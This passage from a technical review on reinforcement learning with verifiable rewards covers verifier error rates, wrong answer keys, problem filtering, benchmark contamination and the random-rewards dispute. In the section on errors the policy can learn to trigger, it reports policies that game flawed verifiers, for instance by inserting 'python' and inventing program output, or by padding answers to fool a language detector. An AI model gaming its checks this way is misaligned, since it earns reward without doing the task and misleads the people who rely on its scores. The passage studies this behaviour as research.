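J measures the strength of the training signal, but a dataset builder who stores labelled solutions also needs to know how many labels are wrong. The table shows how a verifier with 2% false positives and 14% false negatives labels 1,000 attempts. The false negative rate is within the range that Huang and colleagues measured for rule-based checkers in mathematics. The last column compares the gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect solutions with the gap under a perfect verifier.

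| Pass rate | Accepted | Accepted but wrong | Rejected | Rejected but correct | Signal compared with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62 | 19 (31%) | 938 | 7 (0.7%) | 76% |
| 50% | 440 | 10 (2.3%) | 560 | 70 (12.5%) | 85% |
| 80% | 692 | 4 (0.6%) | 308 | 112 (36%) | 73% |
| 95% | 818 | 1 (0.1%) | 182 | 133 (73%) | 47% |

Wrong labels occur mainly among accepted solutions to hard problems and rejected solutions to easy ones. Fine-tuning on accepted solutions is therefore riskiest for hard problems, and penalising rejected solutions is riskiest for easy ones.

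Preference pairs contain both kinds of label. Suppose a builder draws one accepted and one rejected solution at random for each pair.

| What the pair contains | Pass rate 5% | Pass rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution preferred to a wrong one, as intended | 69% | 63% |
| Wrong solution preferred to another wrong one | 30% | 0.4% |
| Correct solution preferred to another correct one | 0.5% | 36% |
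| Wrong solution preferred to a correct one | 0.2% | 0.2% |

About a third of the pairs are faulty for hard and easy problems alike, but very few have the correct and incorrect solutions swapped. The faulty pairs from hard problems teach the policy to prefer whichever mistakes the checker misses. Those from easy problems teach it to prefer notation the checker can parse, which does much less harm. A builder who can recheck only some labels should therefore recheck the accepted solutions to hard problems, of which there are only 62 here, and the rejected solutions to easy ones.

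### Random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by adding random errors to unit-test results, where the chance of an error depended only on whether the solution was correct. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
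|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do, and Gupta and Joshi treat this as a general finding. The formula for the advantage gap suggests that it may apply only to hard problems. At a pass rate of 12.8%, the gap is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The two gaps are equal at a pass rate of 50%, and above that the gap is larger with only false positives. No run in this experiment solved more than about 21% of the validation problems, so it provides little evidence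 about easy ones.

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025) reports the best-known evidence that training tolerates random errors. Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the reward for every attempt at a randomly chosen share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without errors. With 50% reversed, which makes J zero, training failed.

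The size of that improvement is misleading, though. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to". Its accuracy peaked at 70.21% before declining, so most of the improvement from 5% evidently doesn't require correct labels. Accurate rewards raised accuracy 5.6 points above the phrase reward's result, but rewards with 40% errors raised it only 1.8 points above.

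How the errors are distributed within a group matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared several patterns on short Python problems. Reversing a whole group's rewards turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability f, the expected advantage is

(1 − f)A + f(−A) = (1 − 2f)A

so a 10% error rate leaves 80% of the signal. Reversing individual attempts at the same rate gives the same J but did more damage. For Qwen3-8B, the best validation score was 0.900 without errors, 0.891 with 10% of groups reversed and 0.864 with 10% of attempts reversed. A second model, GLM4-9B, showed a similar difference, although some settings had only one or two runs.

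This may be because of hard problems, where all eight attempts in a group can be wrong. Reversing every label in such a group gives eight equal rewards and therefore no update. If each label instead has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong attempt is rewarded, and if exactly one is, its advantage is +2.65. Lv and colleagues did not test independent errors because they expected them to be milder.

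When the labels of whole groups were reversed, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the clean run at error rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Extra training may not always make up for random errors, however. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that the accuracy gap persisted for two small Qwen models on GSM8K, even with many more attempts per problem. Rad and colleagues' own theory allows a permanent gap when training includes a KL penalty, a common term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The pass rate then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J lowers that point.

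### Wrong answer keys that match the model's own mistakes

A wrong reference answer makes the checker reject correct attempts every time the policy meets the problem, so FN = 1. If a share m of the incorrect attempts match the wrong key, FP = m, and for that problem

J = 1 − m − 1 = −m

Training on the problem therefore pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and the push is stronger when the wrong answer in the key is one the policy already tends to give. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* similarly argues that a label influences training only if the policy can produce solutions that match it.

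Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own mistakes as the answer keys. They took supposedly wrong answers from the model and removed those that were correct, which left 12,769 problems. Compared with training on correct keys, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition. On MATH-500, rewarding the model only for putting an answer in a box worked about as well as using the wrong keys.

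The average loss rose steadily with the share of wrong answer keys, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. The training reward did not reveal this harm. The model's average reward was about two and a half times as high with wrong keys as with correct ones, because the model already favoured the answers that the wrong keys marked as correct.

Training on random integers as keys did even worse, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. This is surprising, because the policy should seldom match a random key, which makes m nearly zero. The drop may be because the rare accidental matches got very large advantages. In this experiment's groups of 16, the only rewarded attempt in a group has an advantage of +3.87.

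Gupta and Joshi classify wrong answer keys as systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit. The policy can repeat its old mistake on each problem, but no single behavior earns a reward on all of them. This distinction is not sharp, since a consistent misconception could earn rewards on many problems. They also describe a programming study in which weak tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

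### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

An error is exploitable if it occurs whenever a solution has some feature that the policy can produce at will. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such errors into an otherwise perfect verifier for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained each model for 500 steps and then tested it on 500 new sums. The table gives the accuracy of a single attempt.

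| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
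| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%. Without training, Qwen scored 53.3% when the researchers sampled its likelier outputs more often, so the runs that stopped at 64% to 69% gained less from training than they appear to have.

Systematic false negatives did little harm here because the policy learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo padded its answers with repeated English words until the language detector misidentified their language. Both then improved at the sums. But a policy cannot avoid false negatives if the verifier rejects all answers to one kind of problem, so it gets no signal from those problems.

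The false positives in the last three rows had much worse effects. With the 10% tolerance, nearly every attempt earned a reward by about step 50, so the groups no longer contained the reward differences that GRPO learns from. The two trigger words led to different results because the models still did the arithmetic properly after beginning with "Certainly", but to use the word "python" they wrote a program they could not run and then made up its result.

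Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect verifier would give outputs containing the trigger. In the earlier example of eight attempts, two of them correct, a trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong attempt has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58)/2 = 0.58, and a trigger that appears only in wrong attempts has −0.58. The researchers repeated the experiment with three-word phrases as triggers, including these four.

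| Trigger phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

When a phrase tends to appear in good solutions, the model uses it more often as training continues, and accuracy stops improving once most outputs contain it. A phrase that tends to appear in bad solutions destroys performance if it is common at the start of training, but tends to disappear if it is rare. The last policy learned to repeat its instructions instead of solving the arithmetic problem.

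The verifier's initial error rate therefore predicts the outcome of training poorly. When the researchers narrowed the tolerance so that the verifier accepted only answers that were too high, or only ones that were too low, it made fewer errors at first, but the policy ended up worse. A small tolerance can also be harmful. One instruction-tuned model's performance collapsed at every tolerance they tried except 0.0001, where it stopped improving. For comparison, the training run in *Aryabhata 2* used a tolerance of 0.01 (1%).

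Whether a policy learns to exploit an error also depends on how reliably the error is rewarded. When "python" earned its false reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, probably because a policy that solves most sums earns more by solving them.

Errors of this kind also occur without anyone planting them. The rule-induction models that listed their examples had found one, and model judges make others. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, five of ten training runs that used a model judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

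### How a verifier can be "good enough" while noisy data is "destructive"

Gupta and Joshi attribute the apparent conflict between Plesner and colleagues' title and Zhu and Kang's to the different kinds of error the two studies used. If 20% of verdicts are reversed at random each time the policy attempts a problem, the J factor is 0.6 for every problem, and the errors tend to cancel out over repeated attempts. If 20% of keys are wrong and the policy's incorrect attempts match them 30% of the time, the average J is higher, at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.74. But J is −0.3 on every problem with a wrong key, and returning to those problems reinforces the mistake.

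The disagreement is partly about wording. Lv and colleagues call training robust when it loses 3.8 points at 40% errors. Zhu and Kang call their results destructive, but with half the answer keys wrong, five modified training algorithms finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys. Random errors are the worse kind at a 50% rate, because they stop learning altogether.

The evidence for tolerance of wrong labels also comes mostly from one family of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Some Qwen models improve on older mathematics benchmarks even with random rewards, so a good score after noisy training may not come from the labels. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, although J was still 0.4. The main experiments by Rad and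 colleagues and by Plesner and colleagues do cover programming. Egashira and colleagues include OLMo models with up to 32 billion parameters, but they list formal reasoning among the areas where their findings still need testing.

### Remedies

Gupta and Joshi found no remedy that researchers had shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors alike. Corrected gradients suit random errors with known rates. Cai and colleagues propose two versions. The backward correction changes the reward so that its expected value equals the true correctness. From the equations above, this reward is

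(r − FP)/J

For the verifier with J = 0.84, an accepted solution receives a corrected reward of 1.17 and a rejected one receives −0.02. When J is small, dividing by J magnifies chance fluctuations. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which removes any constant shift or scale and would therefore cancel it. Egashira and colleagues consider the correction equivalent to a change in learning rate.

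The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, which Cai and colleagues estimate by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test with injected format-dependent false negatives, but the gains with real verifiers were 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, which also estimates the error rates before correcting for them, reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics with trained reward models.

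When answer keys were wrong, the forward correction failed even when Zhu and Kang used the true error rate. A single rate for the whole dataset does not distinguish problems where J is 1 from those where it is negative. Xin also points out that these corrections need error rates as inputs, but most audits publish only one overall figure.

A second verifier can recheck rejected answers to catch false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, the small model described earlier, added 2.6 to 2.8 points. Another combination of rules and a model added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

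The benefit of a second verifier should depend on the pass rate. Suppose it accepts 90% of the correct solutions that the first verifier rejected and 2% of the wrong ones. At a pass rate of 80%, the share of rejected solutions that are correct falls from 36% to about 6%. At 5%, the second verifier accepts 19 more wrong solutions for every six correct ones it recovers, so the share of accepted solutions that are wrong rises from 31% to 43%. It would be better to use the second verifier only on problems where the first already accepts many attempts.

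Gupta and Joshi found that relabelling was the only remedy that worked for wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang tested it on 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model must turn into database queries. Of these, 372 needed changes. One researcher corrected each faulty example and another checked the correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than after training on the originals. Relabelling takes expert time, but 600 examples were enough to raise scores.

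When a policy can exploit a verifier's errors, training needs a better verifier for at least some steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated between their faulty verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and also learned to solve the sums. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and gave no signal, so the policy learned only from the perfect one.

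Developers can also retrain a model judge on the texts that have fooled it. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, retraining cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses recurred. A new search still found texts that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

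## Choosing the problems: difficulty, mixture of domains and leakage

Even with perfect labels, many problems contribute nothing to training, because GRPO makes no update from a problem when every attempt in its group gets the same reward. A problem is useful only while the policy solves it on some attempts but not all.

### The chance of a mixed group

Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p and makes G independent attempts. The chance that the group contains both correct and incorrect attempts is

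1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where p^G is the chance that all the attempts are correct and (1 − p)^G the chance that all are wrong. With eight attempts, about 8% of groups are mixed at a pass rate of 1%, 34% at 5% and 99% at 50%. The formula is symmetric, so a pass rate of 95% also gives 34%. The p here belongs to a single problem. If the policy always solves half of a dataset and never solves the other half, the average pass rate is 50% and no group is ever mixed.

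Larger groups are mixed more often, but they don't reduce the number of attempts needed to get a mixed group on hard problems. At a pass rate of 1%, doubling the group from 8 to 16 attempts raises the chance that it is mixed to 15%, but the policy still makes roughly 100 attempts for each mixed group.

Small groups also distort the size of the update. Gupta and Joshi report that group-relative advantages are too low for hard problems and too high for easy ones. At a pass rate of 1%, a correct attempt beats the expected reward by 0.99. But the mean reward of a mixed group of eight is at least 1/8, so the measured difference is at most 0.875. At a pass rate of 99%, the true difference is 0.01 and the measured one is at least 0.125. (These figures are before division by the standard deviation.)

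### Filtering problems and discarding groups

The simplest response is to measure pass rates before training and drop the problems that are too easy or too hard. But a few attempts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, a filter that requires at least one success in eight attempts will drop that problem 66% of the time.

The pass rate also has to come from the model being trained. He et al. filtered problems by Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate, but they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much weaker model, so the filter could not show which problems that model would sometimes solve.

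DAPO filters during training instead. It attempts more problems than it needs, discards those whose attempts are all correct or all incorrect, and repeats until the batch is full. He et al. used this method, drawing 384 problems at a time, with 16 attempts at each, to fill a batch of 128. Zeng et al. call the share of problems that remain after this filtering the effective prompt ratio. A low ratio slows every training step, because generating attempts usually takes most of the computation.

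Discarding groups whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect changes the mixture of problems the policy learns from. If half the problems are puzzles with a pass rate of 5% and half are mathematics problems with a pass rate of 50%, puzzles make up about a quarter of the remaining groups of eight.

Pardinas and colleagues describe this effect in their five-domain training run, along with a second imbalance in which domains with faster attempts and checks finish more attempts. In the first logged period, function calling (writing a correct call to a program) supplied 20.5% of finished attempts against a target of 10%, and logic puzzles 5.7% against a target of 15%. Their sampler multiplies each domain's target weight by the ratio of its target share to its actual share, within limits of 0.1 and 10, so a domain at half its target gets twice its usual weight before rescaling. By step 250,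 the average deviation from the targets was 0.027 percentage points. However, the sampler counts attempts before any are discarded, so hard domains can still end up under-represented. Pardinas and colleagues did not test whether the correction improves accuracy.

A filter that discards uniform groups also keeps groups that look mixed only because the verifier accepted a wrong attempt. If a verifier accepts 2% of wrong attempts, 15% of groups of eight will look mixed on a problem that the policy never solves. With a perfect verifier, a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time produces mixed groups about half as often.

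### Raising the difficulty as the policy improves

A problem generator can avoid much of this waste by producing harder problems as the policy improves. In Zeng and colleagues' system, RLVE, each of the 400 environments has a difficulty level, such as the length of a list to sort. Training starts at level 0. The system tracks the policy's accuracy at the highest level in use and adds a new level when accuracy reaches 90%. It draws problems evenly from a window of recent levels and drops the lowest level when the window gets too wide. At a pass rate of 90%, 57% of groups of eight solutions still contain both correct and incorrect ones, so the policy can still learn from these problems.

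The levels have to increase in difficulty. Zeng and colleagues designed each environment so that solving a harder problem includes solving an easier one. For example, anyone who can sort eleven numbers can sort ten, by adding a number smaller than the rest and removing it afterwards.

To test the design, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on sorting and on multiplication, with either adaptive or fixed difficulty. With levels fixed at 0 to 1, the effective prompt ratio eventually fell to zero because the model had mastered all the problems. With levels fixed at 0 to 100, the model kept learning, but far fewer of the problems were suitable. Adaptive training did as well as or better than training on levels 0 to 20, even though that range had an unfair advantage because the test problems came from about the same range.

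In joint training on 256 environments, the highest difficulty level reached after 400 steps varied by environment from 0 to 12. Adaptive training outperformed training on a fixed difficulty range of 0 to 20 for all four models tested. The fixed range was a weak baseline because many of its problems were harder than any the adaptive runs had reached, though no single range would have suited all the environments.

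Stojanovski and colleagues found a similar benefit on one small task, spelling words backwards. Their model started with three-letter words and got longer ones when its performance passed 70%. It learned faster than a model trained on all lengths from the start, and finished with higher accuracy.

### What a filter removes

Developers can't adjust the difficulty of the problems in a fixed mathematics dataset, so they have to filter or reorder them. The table shows what can happen when a policy improves after the filtering, assuming that training multiplies its odds of solving each problem by ten.

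| Pass rate when graded | Mixed groups of eight | Pass rate after improvement | Mixed groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 9% | 54% |
| 5% | 34% | 34% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 53% |
| 80% | 83% | 98% | 18% |

A filter that keeps pass rates between 20% and 80% would delete the first two rows, although the problem in the second row becomes the most useful of the four. A model's successor may also solve nearly all the problems chosen for that model, while the problems that would suit the successor are no longer in the dataset. Builders can avoid this by keeping every problem and storing its pass rate with the name of the model and the number of attempts. They should still check the hardest problems separately, because those are more likely to have wrong answer keys.

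Pass rates are also a poor guide to how much a model can learn. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of an OLMo model, taken from different points in its original training. Both initially solved 3.5% of a set of generated arithmetic problems. After reinforcement learning with the same correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. A filter based on pass rates would have treated the two checkpoints alike.

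### Does practice on puzzles improve mathematics?

Generators produce puzzles more easily than good mathematics problems, so it matters whether skill at one carries over to the other. The table gives the main results, with scores as percentages.

| Study | Training problems | Test | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Games | Algebra | 23.8 → 45.6 | The untrained model |
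| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8 → 52.9 | The untrained model |
| Stojanovski and colleagues | Algebra | Games | 8.4 → 9.2 | The untrained model |
| He and colleagues | 418 puzzle environments | GSM8K | 82.3 → 91.4 | The untrained model |
| He and colleagues | 418 puzzle environments | AIME 2024 | 9.8 → 14.0 | The untrained model |
| Zeng and colleagues | 400 environments | Six benchmarks | +3.37 points, against +0.49 | More training on the model's previous data |
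| Zeng and colleagues | 400 environments | Six benchmarks | About 2 points ahead | DeepMath-103K, a mathematics dataset |

The first three rows suggest that puzzles help algebra much more than algebra helps puzzles. Yet in a separate experiment, training on games raised accuracy on an unseen game only from 0% to 3.3%, so the algebra gain probably didn't come from mastering constraints. The model may instead have learned to reason at greater length, or to present answers in the form the checker expects. Training on either algebra or games also lowered scores on ARC's visual puzzles by about 2 points.

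He and colleagues' results have a similar weakness, because their comparisons on mathematics don't include a model trained on other data with the same settings. In the published scores they cite from other teams, a model trained on SynLogic's puzzles scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, below their 14.0%, and a method that generates questions and answers for a chosen subject reached 92.1% on GSM8K, slightly above their 91.4%. Answer formats can also produce large apparent gains. When He and colleagues corrected the answer extraction in an earlier evaluation of their starting model on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, its score rose from 62.7% to 70.4% without any further training.

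Zeng and colleagues' comparisons are better controlled. In the first, the starting model had already stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours on its original data. The new environments added 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, while further training on the original data added 0.49 in 3,600. This shows the value of fresh problems, but the old data was at a disadvantage because the model had already learned what it could from it. The comparison with DeepMath-103K is fairer, since both runs started from a model with no previous reinforcement learning and used the same settings and number of steps, though they may not have used exactly the same amount of computation. The generated problems gave better results on two of the mathematics benchmarks and similar results on AIME. However, they include integrals and other mathematical operations as well as puzzles.

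None of these comparisons tests the reverse direction as carefully. The best evidence on it comes from Stojanovski and colleagues, who found that training on algebra produced a small gain on games and a larger one on algorithmic tasks, from 13.5% to 20.7%.

The variety of environments seems to matter more than the number of problems. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments with otherwise identical settings, and accuracy on 50 unseen environments rose with each increase. He and colleagues kept the total at about 16,000 problems and varied the number of environments. Their models scored 71.2% on BIG-Bench Hard with 25 environments, 69.9% with 100 and 75.2% with 400. The higher score with 25 environments than with 100 suggests that the choice of environments matters as well.

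### Variants on both sides of a split

A test can overstate what a model has learned if the training data contains a near copy of each test problem. Suppose a dataset has five variants of every problem, with different names and numbers, and a builder randomly assigns 10% of all variants to the test set. The chance that the training set contains at least one other variant of a given test problem is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%.

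Grouping variants by what they share and keeping each group in one split prevents this leakage. APRIL, for example, keeps all the broken proofs of a theorem together. For generated puzzles, the way to split depends on what the test is meant to show. New puzzles from a familiar generator can test whether a model has learned that kind of puzzle. To test reasoning more generally, Zeng and colleagues held out 50 complete environments.

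A benchmark's topics can leak into training data even when its problems don't. He et al. drew some of their keywords from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark on which they report large gains. The keywords are only one or two words long, so they can't reveal answers, but they steer training towards the kinds of task in the test. For GSM8K, the researchers compared short descriptions of the benchmark's problems with descriptions of their own and found little similarity.

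### Test problems seen in pretraining

Splitting a dataset carefully doesn't help if the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked for this by giving models the first part of a problem and asking them to continue. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of a MATH-500 question about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power and answered it correctly.

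The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly from its first 60%.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The sharp drop on newer problems is strong evidence of memorisation. Some endings are easy to guess, but mostly when little of the problem is missing. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen completed 17% of the problems and Llama 10%.

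### The dispute over random rewards

Contamination became central to a dispute about what RLVR teaches. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so the J factor is zero and the pass rate should show no systematic trend. There are three competing explanations for the gain.

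Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can change, usually 20% of the old probability in either direction. Random rewards push a token up as often as down, but clipping can upset this balance. In Wu and colleagues' example, a token with a probability of 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so only the lower limit acts on it and the net effect is upward. Training therefore strengthens habits that the model already has. For this model, one such habit is reasoning in Python code without running it. The share of solutions that did this rose from 65% to over 90%, and Interconnects reports in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that accuracy rose with it. Random rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2, perhaps because those models lack a useful habit to strengthen.

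Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely tokens, but argue that the gain comes from memorised answers. They trained on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards gave no reliable gain. However, the two experiments differ in more than leakage, because the correct reward on the arithmetic problems was graded by numerical closeness. Exact answers with many decimals were too rare to use as the only basis for reward. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the same explanation, hypothesising that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

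Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reject both accounts and attribute the gains to the strength of the model. They found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that the gains also appeared without it. A distilled Llama model went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training became unstable. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have been trained on the test problems, did not improve similarly. The Llama result is weak evidence against contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs that both its base model and its teacher had been trained on MATH-500.

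Their theory measures how much reward random labels divert from correct attempts. If n of the G attempts in a group are correct, the expected loss is

n(G − n)/G

For eight attempts, this loss is 2 when four are correct and 0.875 when seven are, so a model that gets most attempts right loses less than one that gets half right, but so does a model that gets only one right. Chen and colleagues therefore add that less of the loss comes from rewarded mistakes once most attempts are correct. The theory explains why random rewards might do a strong model little harm, but not why they would improve it.

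Mao and colleagues' experiments suggest that none of the three explanations is complete. They gave two OLMo 2 checkpoints the same stored attempts and the same random rewards, with 16 runs for each combination. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining and the other from slightly later, after the model had begun training on selected, task-focused data. When the later checkpoint had written the attempts, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Memorised answers can't explain the gain because the problems were newly generated, and the quality of the attempts can't explain the difference between the checkpoints because both received the same ones.

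In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. A checkpoint that began at 20.5% reached 68.5% in its best run when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. Training can apparently make a model use skills it already has, even when there is no problem to solve. The best runs exaggerate the effect, though, since one run in the experiment with stored attempts reached 80% in a group whose average gain was only 4.5 points.

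Part of the original gain may also reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, understate the accuracy of the untrained model. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, a fixed format for prompts, substantially lowered the Qwen base models' scores, and that much of the apparent improvement only recovered what the template had lost. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training.

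Gupta and Joshi consider the mechanism an open question, and note that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. Whatever the explanation, comparing a trained model only with the untrained one can overstate how much correct rewards contribute. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with correct rewards scored 29.1 points higher than the untrained model, but only 7.7 points higher than the one trained with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random-reward runs as controls and testing on several model families.

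The transfer results need the same caution. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, Qwen2.5-3B gained 9.7 points on MATH, while Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.1. Zeng and colleagues' comparison with DeepMath-103K needs less caution because both runs started from the same model, so any gain that comes only from bringing out its existing skills should appear in both.
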